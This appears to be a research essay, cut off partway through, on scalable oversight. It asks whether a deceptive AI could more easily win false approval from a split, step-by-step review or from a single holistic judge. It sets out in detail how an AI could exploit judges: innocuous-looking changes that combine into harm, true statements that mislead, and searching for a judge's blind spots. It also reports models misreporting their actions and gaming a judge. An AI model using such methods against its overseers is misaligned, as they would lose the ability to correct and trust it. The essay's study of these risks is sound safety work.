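# Whether a deceptive AI could more easily exploit step-by-step endorsement or a single judge's endorsement

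## Two ways an overseer can endorse an AI's proposal

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The overseer usually cannot reproduce the AI's reasoning or computation, so an oversight method must stay reliable without this ability, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states. The overseer supervises by endorsement, which means approving an answer or a plan. The approval then permits the AI to act or rewards it in training.

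An overseer can endorse an AI's proposal in two ways. It can split the proposal into small questions, have different judges answer them, and combine the answers into a verdict. Or it can give the whole proposal to one judge, with an explanation and time to think it over. The two methods have different weaknesses, so an AI seeking approval for something harmful might find one much easier to exploit. That would affect which verdict the overseer should follow when the two conflict.

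### Why approval stands in for a check

Many tasks need no endorsement in this sense. A program can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can tell whether a photograph shows a cat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes tasks like these from tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single human cannot perform these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge how well an AI performs them.

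Waiting for results is a poor substitute. In Christiano and his co-authors' example of designing a public transit system, each new data point takes ten years to arrive. User-reported satisfaction is easier to measure, and it may track long-term benefit to society fairly well until an AI is trained hard to increase it. The AI may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

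So the overseer falls back on approval, but the judge gets help, more time than a quick glance would take, or both. The hope is that this approval will match what a full check would have found.

Suppose that an AI proposes twelve changes to the way a pension fund makes and reverses trades. One change moves settlement, the moment at which a trade becomes final, to earlier in the day. Another sends all requests for reversal through a single desk. A third lets smaller trades go ahead without a second signature. Each of the twelve is reasonable, and a competent reviewer would pass it. Together they leave no human able to reverse a trade in time. A trustee who understood all of this would reject the plan, yet nothing visibly fails on the day the fund adopts it. The harm appears only when somebody needs to undo a trade and cannot. (The example is small enough to follow by hand, which the cases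 that worry researchers would not be.)

### The decomposed verdict

The first route produces a decomposed verdict, which is built from answers to small questions, each given by a judge who sees only part of the problem. The research organisation Ought studied the general idea as "factored cognition". Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy has fifteen minutes of its own but, from your point of view, replies at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants too, and so on.

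For the pension fund, the procedure would run roughly as follows. Someone receives the question "Should the fund adopt this plan?" and writes down smaller questions whose answers would help, perhaps one for each change. Each question goes to a separate judge, who sees only the material for that question. The judge of the settlement change, for example, reads about costs and market rules but not about the reversal desk. A judge whose question is still too large splits it again. Once the questions are small enough, the judges answer them directly. At each level, the person who asked the questions combines the replies into their own answer and returns it to whoever asked them, until the original question is answered.

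In the transit example, Christiano and his co-authors split the comparison of two designs into usefulness, total cost and a search for risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and so on. Whoever combines the answers still has to judge how to weigh disruption now against maintenance later, and which risks are acceptable. But that person works from summaries, which will leave out a danger if nobody asked a question that revealed it.

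Paul Christiano described the idealised form of the procedure in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post that first appeared in 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. This setup is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered it as the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems.

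One worry is that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever answers it. Vaniver, a reader, replied under the post that Hugh can answer whatever he is able to and split only the rest. For example, he might see that three lemmas would prove a mathematical conjecture and ask for each separately. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller ones, and eventually a copy writes out a proof without splitting the question further.

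Estimates of what such a tree could achieve are guesses. A reader, cousin_it, asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and ten queries. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies of the person. In reply, paulfchristiano estimated that it could get roughly from not having calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader answered that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

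The same reader also suggested that HCH might settle on a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever consults it into returning that same answer. paulfchristiano agreed that several solutions fit the definition when the queries can continue without end, and that ruling out a bad one would take work. So the idealised tree isn't guaranteed to exclude a corrupting answer, even before anyone tries to approximate it with real machines.

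Iterated amplification is the training scheme meant to approximate HCH. It starts with a human expert H and an AI model X that at first answers at random. The expert may call on several copies of X for help, and the combination, which the paper writes as Amplify^H(X), answers questions somewhat better than X alone. Training then runs four processes in parallel:

1. The expert takes a question Q, asks a subquestion Q₁ and receives the answer A₁ from X. After k such exchanges the expert gives an answer A to the original question.
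2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate the expert's choices of subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes the expert's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without the intermediate steps.

As X improves, the combination improves too, and X is trained to match the improved version. If each answer draws on k subanswers and the process goes n levels deep, the final model substitutes for roughly kⁿ copies of the expert, hence the paper's phrase "exponentially large team".

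The published evidence is narrow. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. The scheme needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that these results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

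The experiments also did not include an adversary. According to the paper, the copies of X have an advantage over human organisations because they have no politics or conflicting preferences, having been trained only to solve the problem in front of them. That is a fair description only if the model has learned what its trainers wanted, which is the point in dispute. Training also discards the decomposition. The finished model may treat a problem as a whole, so a training signal built up in small steps can still produce an AI whose own reasoning nobody has followed step by step.

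### The holistic verdict

The second route, the holistic verdict, is more familiar because boards, judges and editors use it every day. One reflective judge reads the entire proposal and an explanation of it, takes time to consider it, asks questions and decides. For the pension fund, a trustee would see all twelve changes at once, with the AI's account of what each is for and how they fit together, and would have perhaps a week to think.

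Unlike the reviewers of single changes, the trustee sees the whole plan. Someone who has run a trading desk may look at it and sense that something is wrong before being able to say what. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on what the overseer in Christiano's scheme is supposed to be, argues that people have implicit knowledge that helps them when they see a whole task, and that some of it is lost when the task is divided into pieces. The loss is worst in the strictest versions of the scheme, which let each judge see only a few words at a time.

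The trustee gives up distance from the AI. The explanation usually comes from the system that made the proposal, and the endorsement depends on the trustee's judgment alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in what researchers call consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer and no opponent replies. More time to reflect may help the trustee find the flaw, but the trustee also spends that time reasoning from an explanation someone else wrote.

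Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, combines elements of both routes. The judge may hear a case about the whole question, but the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has only a small disagreement to settle.

Both verdicts are meant to match what the overseer would conclude with enough knowledge and thought. HCH uses many copies of the overseer to reach that conclusion, while the holistic approach gives a single overseer better conditions for judging. If the two verdicts on a proposal differ, at least one of them doesn't match that conclusion.

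### When the two verdicts disagree

Twelve reviewers may each approve one change, and the person who combines their answers may see no reason to refuse, while the trustee who reads the full plan rejects it. A fluent explanation may also persuade the trustee, while a reviewer asked a narrow question about the reversal desk discovers that it closes before the last trades settle. The overseer can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them to believe.

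Somebody must decide in advance which verdict is authoritative, meaning which one takes effect. If that verdict serves as a permission, it determines whether the fund adopts the plan. If it serves as a training reward, it determines which outputs the AI learns to produce. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the second use. A weaker judge decides whether a stronger model's answer is correct, and that decision becomes a label the stronger model could learn from.

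If an overseer wrongly permits a plan, one bad plan gets through, which may be serious enough if the plan disables the means of correcting it. A wrong reward can affect many later outputs, because training compares many outputs and strengthens whatever scored well. The model can therefore learn to regularly exploit a weakness that the judge shows only occasionally.

A cautious fund could compromise by requiring both approvals before acting, so that either verdict could block a plan. It would have to accept turning down some good plans. In training, however, every output needs a score, and the model learns to satisfy whatever formula combines the two verdicts. The choice between verdicts then depends on whether accuracy (being right more often on ordinary cases) or security (being harder for an adversary to fool) matters more.

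### What counts as a deceptive AI

A deceptive AI, as the term is used here, chooses its outputs to win endorsement for things a fully informed overseer would reject. If it succeeds, it has obtained a false endorsement. An AI would be deceptive if it designed the twelve changes so that each would pass but together they removed the fund's power to reverse trades. An AI that proposed the same plan by mistake would not be deceptive, though the trustees would be no better off.

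The word "chooses" sets a demanding standard. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, requires functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its outputs on that basis. Much misleading output does not meet that standard. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) compares such output to that of a person who is told to read out a misleading script. The listener ends up with a false belief, but the person reading did not devise the strategy. A language model can likewise reproduce a deceptive pattern from its training data or prompt.

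Deception is nonetheless a current concern. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in these tests than its predecessor had, including inaccurate accounts of the actions it had taken. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become more capable at complex tasks. Neither article offers evidence on whether it misreported its actions to gain approval.

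Training can select misleading outputs even when nothing in the system intends to mislead. If judges sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, rewarding approval encourages the model to produce answers that sound right, whether or not they are. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this effect under reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model to score well on a learned imitation of human ratings. They gave people three minutes to judge answers about a long story and ten minutes to judge a computer program. After training, the judges' approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, while correctness barely changed. In one setting, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

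Those figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model in the story task was not given the story, and that the answering model received so little of it that roughly 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they used a newer model and restored the missing text, the effect reversed, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has happened in production systems trained on users' reactions. Their criticism does not refute the mechanism, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown.

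*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a more recent case, with an AI judge instead of human judges. In preliminary runs, an AI critic trained to argue before the judge soon dominated the game with long-winded outputs, because the judge favoured length. The paper regards this kind of exploitation as the default outcome of training with debate unless designers restrict the players. It could happen without the critic intending to deceive, but intent affects how far the problem can grow. *From Hallucination to Scheming* argues that the training distribution limits unintended deception, whereas only the model's capabilities limit strategic deception.

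## What it means to exploit an endorsement

An AI exploits an endorsement when it obtains a false one by choosing what the judge sees. Every judge makes mistakes, so some bad plans will pass by chance, without any exploitation. In the pension fund, a reviewer who misreads a settlement rule and passes a bad change has made an ordinary error. If the AI worded the change as it did because reviewers tend to misread that rule, it has exploited the reviewer.

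A formal version appears in the work of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, on training from human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. In their example, an assistant tries to install some software and fails. If it hides the error message, the evaluator sees a clean log and may prefer that run to one in which the error shows. Write G for the true value of what the AI did, and G_obs for the value the evaluator expects after seeing the log. The overestimation error is

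E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G),

which is zero unless the evaluator thinks better of the run than it deserves. Training on the evaluator's approval pushes G_obs up whether or not G follows. Lang and colleagues prove that if such training yields an AI that falls short of the best possible behaviour, the AI either makes its work look better than it is, or pays a real cost to make a good impression, or does both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

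The gap closes when the evaluator knows exactly how the AI chooses its actions and reasons perfectly about the consequences, a case they call unrealistic. Exploitation therefore depends partly on the judge not knowing how the AI selected what to show. A trustee would read the twelve changes very differently knowing that the AI had searched thousands of possible sets of changes for one that reviewers would pass.

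### What the AI controls

Lang and colleagues leave out an AI that reports on its own results. In an approval process, a deceptive AI may control that and a good deal more:

- the proposal, meaning which twelve changes it puts forward out of all those it could have devised;
- the explanation, including what it omits;
- the split into parts, if the AI writes the subquestions and so decides which changes any one reviewer sees together;
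- the answers to subquestions, if copies of the AI stand in for human reviewers, as they do in iterated amplification;
- the number of attempts it may make;
- live conversation with the judge, in which it can respond to each doubt as it arises.

Which route is easier to exploit depends on what the AI controls. If it controls only the proposal, the answer depends largely on whether the harm is visible in the separate parts. Controlling the explanation affects the holistic verdict more, because the trustee reads all of it while a reviewer of one change reads at most a fragment. Controlling the split or the answers to subquestions could remove most of the protection that the decomposed verdict offers, but it doesn't affect a trustee who never uses them. Live conversation gives the AI the most opportunity to deceive when a single judge has a week to talk with it.

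Rules can limit that conversation. In the original proposal for debate, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AIs take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Each AI still addresses the judge directly, but its opponent also chooses part of what the judge sees.

### Accuracy and security

An overseer's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct in ordinary cases, which nobody chose in order to mislead it. Refusing a good plan lowers accuracy just as approving a bad one does. Ordinary cases will rarely include a plan as carefully built as the twelve changes, so a judge's accuracy is weak evidence of how the judge would handle such a plan.

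A judge is secure to the extent that it is hard for an adversary to find an input that the judge wrongly endorses. Christiano considers how hard bad inputs are to find a more meaningful measure than how common they are. If they are hard enough to find, nobody will come across one in practice.

Proposals that fool a judge can be rare but easy to find. Suppose that one proposal in ten billion fools a certain trustee. Random guessing would take about ten billion tries. But if all of those proposals cite a particular auditor whom the trustee never questions, an AI that has noticed this can write one on the first try. The share of proposals that fool the trustee therefore sets only an upper limit on how hard it is to find one, since an adversary with no better method can always guess.

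### Why more copies of a judge may not help

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. If three judges each err independently on 1% of cases, a majority is wrong only when at least two err together, which has probability 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03%. Christiano treats such independent errors as a problem of reliability. Security concerns inputs that fool the judge consistently, and voting makes these more likely to succeed because it makes the group more likely to do whatever each copy of the judge usually does. If an argument persuades the judge nine times in ten, a majority of three copies accepts it about 97% of the time.

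Jury theory has a similar result. Condorcet's theorem states that if each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors err independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) change one assumption by having all jurors see the same evidence. They distinguish the "ideal" vote, based on the best possible reading of the evidence, from the correct vote, which matches the facts. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the ideal vote may be "guilty". As the jury grows, its majority approaches the ideal vote, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit.

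In Dietrich and List's model, a jury gets misleading evidence by chance. A deceptive AI selects the evidence, so misleading evidence can be far more likely than in an ordinary trial. Dietrich and List also assume that each juror reads any given body of evidence correctly more than half the time. An AI could look for a presentation that breaks this assumption, and a larger jury would then be more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

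AI judges share many mistakes even when nobody is trying to cause them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items that ask how one sentence bears on another: whether it follows, conflicts or neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ = 0.391, into an effective number of independent votes:

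k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Choosing better judges doesn't necessarily solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from three companies. Each was right on 91–93% of comparisons between answers, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Weaker open models made quite different mistakes. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

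Neither study included an adversary, so neither measured security. But an adversary who could find inputs like Kohli's 51 items would fool nine judges as easily as one. HCH also relies on copies of a single judge, but the copies see different material instead of voting on the same thing. Whether that makes them harder to fool is a separate question.

### Two hundred attempts

An invented example shows how far accuracy and security can diverge. Suppose an overseer can use either of two routes, X and Y. (Either the decomposed or the holistic verdict could turn out to resemble X.) Let s be the share of harmful proposals that a route endorses. If an AI makes n independent attempts to get a harmful proposal endorsed, they all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false endorsement is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

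| | Route X | Route Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary cases | 3% | 8% |
| Harmful proposals wrongly endorsed (s) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average number of attempts until one succeeds | 50 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts | 98% | 2% |

Route X is more accurate than Route Y but much less secure. Most of Route Y's additional errors could be rejections of sound plans, which cost the fund money but don't let anything harmful through.

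A small test could easily miss the failures of route Y. Testers who submitted 1,000 harmful proposals to it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no false endorsement. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the same problem with a more general formula, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which gives each attempt its own probability of success pᵢ. They use a sample of 900 queries to forecast rare failures across 90,000. When they forecast misuse, their estimate of the worst query's risk was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. But they assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution and that nobody adapts to earlier failures, and a deceptive AI might violate either assumption.

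The figures for X and Y depend on similar assumptions. The formula treats attempts as independent, yet 200 rewordings of one plan might all fail for the same reason and count for little more than a single attempt. But an AI that learns from each refusal would do better than the formula predicts.

The AI also needs a way to tell which attempts work. The overseer's verdicts can provide that feedback, and in training the reward does so automatically. Otherwise, the AI needs a good model of the judge so that it can test its attempts privately. The trustees would much rather face an AI without such a model, because having to reject a long run of harmful plans would give them ample warning. An AI that can predict their verdicts discards the plans they would reject and submits only one they would approve.

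The cause of the errors matters as well as their rate. If route X's 2% consists of random lapses, a majority vote of three judges cuts it to about 0.12%, and the chance of a success in 200 attempts falls from 98% to 21%. If the 2% comes from a fixed blind spot, voting changes nothing, and an AI that knows the blind spot needs only one attempt. Likewise, if route Y's rare failures share a feature that the AI can recognise, Y might be easier to exploit than X, despite the figures in the table. An error rate measured on a sample of harmful proposals is therefore evidence about security, but fairly weak evidence if whoever wrote the proposals was less inventive than the adversary.

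### By what standard is a judge misled?

Counting false endorsements requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, but the annotators were divided on many items, so some of the 51 shared errors may be defensible readings. Lang and colleagues' overestimation error also requires a true value G for comparison, and nobody can look up the true value of a pension-fund plan.

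One possible standard is what the overseer would decide with full information. Philosophers have proposed something close to this as an account of a person's good. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes the idea roughly as what a person would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her. Rosati objects that people might not recognise their fully informed selves as authorities over them, as Fumagalli (2025) reports in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Other critics call the notion of complete information "inescapably normative", because specifying it requires value judgements. Fumagalli gives up the ideal version, with its complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, and defends a more modest one that requires accurate information and careful judgement, in amounts that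 can vary with the choice. He writes about welfare rather than oversight, but the modest version suits an overseer better too.

It handles the pension-fund plan well. Learning what the twelve changes do together is enough to make the trustee reject the plan. A trustee who understood this and still accepted the plan for its lower costs would have different values from her colleagues, and nobody would have misled her. The case is easy because the decisive fact fits in a sentence. If the danger took a thousand pages to explain, someone would have to choose which pages she read and in what order, and those choices might change her verdict.

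Later regret is easier to observe, and initial approval can be a poor guide to what people think once they know more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people shop with help from a chatbot that could see product details hidden from them. When the chatbot's model was trained on immediate approval, people at first rated the service 3.74 out of 5 on average. After they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate was 64%. When the model was trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account, the average barely changed (3.69, then 3.71) and the regret rate was 23%.

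In the shop, people learned the truth within minutes. The trustees might not regret their decision until a reversal failed, which might take ten years or never happen. They might also regret a sound plan that failed through bad luck. Simulated outcomes could prompt that first kind of regret sooner, but only if the simulation included an attempted reversal. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI's own model of the world can supply the simulation, as long as the simulation stays independent of what the AI told the user. A deceptive AI could break that condition by shaping both.

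An outcome check doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. The shopping study scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the buyer's requirement, and otherwise by how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. The researchers could do this because they had written the product list themselves. For the pension fund, a yearly review of returns, costs and failed settlements would not reveal the flaw in the plan. A drill in which staff tried to reverse a test trade would reveal it, but someone who thought of that drill could have asked before the vote whether staff could reverse a trade.

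The full-information standard is the only one the plan fails on the day the trustees vote, so the definition of a false endorsement uses it. Regret and outcome checks can show later that an endorsement was false, but one that passes them may still be false.

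## Harmless steps that add up to a harmful plan

The twelve reviewers could pass the pension-fund plan without any of them making a mistake, in three ways. Small risks may add up (accumulation). Several changes may be dangerous only when they are in force together (interaction). The AI's statements about the plan may all be true but together leave a false impression (misleading implication). A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

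### Accumulation

Suppose each of the twelve changes independently adds a 1% chance of a serious loss. The fund allows up to 2% for a single change, so every reviewer approves. The chance that none of the twelve causes a serious loss is 0.99¹², or 88.6%, so the plan carries an 11.4% chance of serious loss. The trustees' limit for a whole plan is 5%. The sixth change takes the total past that limit, to 5.9%, but a reviewer who sees only one change can't know that it is the sixth.

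If the reviewers report each step's risk as a number instead of just approving it, adding up the risks is enough to fix this. Here the twelve risks add up to 12%. The plan's true risk can't exceed that sum, whether or not the risks are independent, so a fund with a 5% limit will stay within it by refusing every plan with a higher sum. It will also refuse some plans that it could safely adopt. If all twelve losses would follow from the same event, such as the failure of one bank, the true risk might be only 1%, but the reviewers' separate answers don't show that the losses are connected. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's report on trials of debate with human debaters and judges, describes the same difficulty for debaters who give a separate probability for each answer.

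A limit on the sum is harder to evade than a limit on each change. An AI can get a change with a 3% risk past the 2% rule by presenting it as two changes of 1.5%, but that does not lower the sum. The AI could still evade the limit on the sum by submitting the changes as twelve separate plans over a year, each well under 5%, unless somebody keeps a running total across plans.

The total risk is accurate only if the estimates for each step are. If the AI puts each risk at 0.01% instead of 1%, the total falls to 0.12%, and people will seldom discover the lie from experience, because a change with a 1% risk does no damage 99 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano consider a debater who gives a statement a 99.99% chance of being true when the honest figure is 98%. A judge who prefers whichever figure fits the outcome better will side with the debater who exaggerates 98% of the time. They propose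 scoring the probabilities themselves, with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that honest estimates score better on average.

### Interaction

Before the plan, staff have three ways to undo a mistaken small trade. A second signatory can void it by withdrawing their signature. The trader who placed it can cancel it directly. The back office can recall it until it settles in the evening.

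One change drops the second signature for small trades. Another sends every reversal request through a single desk, which takes two hours to act. A third makes trades final one hour after they are placed. Any two of these changes leave staff at least one way to prevent or reverse a mistaken small trade. For instance, without the third change, trades settle in the evening, so the desk has plenty of time to reverse one. With all three, a mistaken small trade needs no second signature and becomes final before the desk can reverse it.

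Each reviewer can truthfully write that staff will still have other ways to reverse a trade. But each approval relies on a safeguard that another reviewer is helping to remove. A running total of risks would not help here, because each change adds almost no risk on its own.

The reviewers could check combinations of changes instead. Twelve changes form 4,083 combinations of two or more, including 66 pairs and 220 triples. Checking them all at fifteen minutes each would take one reviewer about 1,000 hours. A plan with forty changes has about 1.1 trillion combinations, so checking every one soon becomes impossible.

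Because the fund intends to adopt all twelve changes, someone could review only the full set, but they would have to read the whole plan, which the decomposed route was meant to avoid. If reviewers check combinations of at most three changes to keep their questions small, an AI that knows this can design a plan in which the harm requires four. Checking larger combinations makes such a plan harder to design, but the reviewers' workload grows much faster than the number of changes the AI has to coordinate.

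### Misleading implication

The AI also has to make a case for the plan, and reviewers may check that case one statement at a time. Under the plan, trades will become final after one hour, so staff won't be able to reverse mistaken ones. Suppose the AI's case leaves this out and says that a trained specialist will handle every reversal request, that the desk will act on each within two hours, and that staff reversed all 31 mistaken trades last year. Reviewers look up each statement and find it true, but a trustee who reads them will probably conclude that staff will be able to reverse mistaken trades under the new plan.

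The reader infers the false belief, so a reviewer checking the statements has nothing false to mark. Barnes and Christiano list this among the problems they found in debate. Under their structured rules, each debater makes several claims, the debate moves on to one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. If the opponent has made only true claims, an honest debater has no good claim to dispute.

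Ambiguity can produce a similar effect, but it has a different remedy. "Staff can reverse any trade" is true if reversing includes buying the shares back the next morning at the new price, but false if it means cancelling the trade. A dishonest debater can use whichever meaning helps it at the time. Barnes and Christiano propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. This would settle what the AI meant by "reverse", but it wouldn't help with the facts about the specialist, the two hours and the 31 trades, which were never ambiguous.

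### Asking what the user wants

Christiano has his own example of harmless steps with a harmful result, and in it nobody sets out to deceive. He imagines a group of helpers, all trying to be useful, who split up a request. One subquestion is "What does the user want?", and the answer is a description of the user's values. The next is which behaviour is best according to those values. He writes that he would then have produced incorrigible behaviour by accident, "after taking innocuous steps". (A corrigible system, roughly, is one that tries to help its user and keeps the user in control.)

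For the pension fund, a helper might answer the first subquestion that the trustees want high returns and low costs. Reversals cost money, so a search for the plan that best fits those values could easily produce the twelve changes. The description left out the trustees' wish to be able to undo mistakes, perhaps because nobody thought it needed saying. The harder the second helper searches, the more likely its plan is to exploit such an omission. A trustee who objects becomes an obstacle, because a correction would lower the plan's score. One helper approved a description and another approved a search for something good, but nobody approved an all-out search for whatever scores highest on a rough guess at what the trustees want.

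*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses the same pair of subquestions to illustrate a split that isn't corrigible, because the resulting action fits an approximate model of the user's values, and that model could be wrong. When a reader raised the possibility of a better model or a gentler search, Christiano argued that asking which behaviour is best by those values will never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimisation.

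Wei Dai, who doubted that small questions could preserve corrigibility at all, asked Christiano what the helpers should do instead. Christiano replied that the two subquestions are a fine way to predict which action the user would judge to be best, but a bad way to decide what to do. To decide, he said, a helper should ask what it should do given that its best guess about the user's values is V.

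The difference matters even when V is probably right. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the trustees don't care about reversals and the plan is worth 10 units to them, and a 10% chance that they care a great deal and it is worth −200. A helper that considers only the likelier values recommends the plan. If the helper allows for being wrong, the plan's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. If asking the trustees first lowers the value by 1 unit, then asking, and dropping the plan if they object, has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

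Wei Dai replied that he had assumed the description would include this uncertainty. Christiano said that, in addition to this uncertainty, the helper must keep in mind that V is supposed to be *the user's* values. Otherwise it has no particular reason to treat what the user says as evidence about V. He added that if the helper's reasoning leads to a step such as making sure a meddlesome human can't stop it, it should recognise that the step is bad. He admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to remain corrigible.

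His clarification makes the example less alarming for helpers who understand it, since a small change of wording avoids the problem. But splitting a task can undo that change. The person who works out the best plan may receive the list of values without being told that it is a guess, or without being told whose values they are. Each helper could then answer their own question competently, and the resulting plan would still be one that nobody should have sought.

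### Asking whether the parts support the whole

An overseer could also ask whether the parts support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's rules for debate include the question "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" in every round. They call this the meta-debate question and offer it as the solution to misleading implications. It lets a debater who can't dispute any single claim argue that the claims together don't support the conclusion. In the pension-fund debate, the honest AI would point out that a desk that takes two hours is useless when trades become final after one. The next round would be about those two numbers, which any judge can compare.

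The judge in that debate doesn't need to read the whole plan, because the opposing AI has read it and picked out the two facts that need to be considered together. This is an advantage over a tree of separate reviewers, but it depends on the opponent being honest, understanding the plan about as well as the AI that wrote it, and being able to point out the problem. That last condition may be impossible to meet when the argument is long enough.

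With no opponent, the person at the top of the tree has to answer from whatever the reviewers send up, and twelve approvals are not enough. A harmless version of the plan would move settlement forward by only a few minutes, leaving it in the evening. Reviewers of single changes would approve all twelve changes in both the harmful and harmless versions. Anyone who sees only the approvals must therefore give both plans the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Greater intelligence at the top would not help, because the approvals don't contain the information needed to tell the plans apart.

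The reviewers could report more than their approval. One number from each is enough to catch harm that accumulates across steps. To catch harm that arises from how steps interact, they could also state what their approval depends on. The reviewer of the signature rule might write "safe as long as traders can cancel directly or the desk can act before settlement". The reviewer of the desk would report that traders can no longer cancel directly and that the desk takes two hours, and the reviewer of settlement would report the one-hour limit. Twelve such notes fit on a page or two, so one person can read them together and see that the condition fails.

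Whoever reads that page is doing the holistic judge's job with less material. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggests something similar, in which a highly competent human overseer gets a summary of the relevant factors. The stricter version of the scheme, with a low-bandwidth overseer, rules this out. That overseer may see only inputs small enough that every possible one could be tested for safety, and the limit applies to answers to subquestions as well as to the original question. The overseer can pass an answer to another copy without reading it, but can't read twelve notes together.

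The overseer could also split the additional question. Three people might each check whether a different group of four changes fits together, and a fourth person might combine their replies. The fourth person would miss any danger that spans the groups unless the replies mention it, and so faces the original problem with fewer pieces. Eventually somebody must decide, without further help, whether a set of answers justifies the conclusion.

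Asking about the whole plan therefore does bring back the holistic judge, but in a form that is somewhat harder to deceive. A trustee who reads the reviewers' notes doesn't have to read the AI's explanation, so the AI has fewer ways to persuade her. But the notes help only if the reviewers mention the details that matter. If the reviewer of the desk describes its staff and costs but not its speed, the trustee will approve the plan for much the same reason as before. Who writes the summary therefore matters as much as who reads it. If a deceptive AI gets to condense twelve long reviews into one page, it regains most of its lost influence over the trustee.

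### The questions put to the Spock jury

Courts have had to consider the effects of dividing a verdict into questions. In *United States v. Spock*, the First Circuit (1969), a federal appeals court in Boston, reviewed the convictions of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and three others for conspiring to encourage resistance to the military draft. The trial judge had asked the jury to answer ten yes-or-no questions in addition to giving the usual verdict of guilty or not guilty. He added the questions on his own initiative and worded them without consulting the defendants, who objected.

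The first three questions were whether the defendants had conspired to counsel, aid, or abet men to refuse military service, with a separate question for each verb. The next six used the same verbs for notices of classification and registration certificates, and the tenth was about hindering the administration of the draft.

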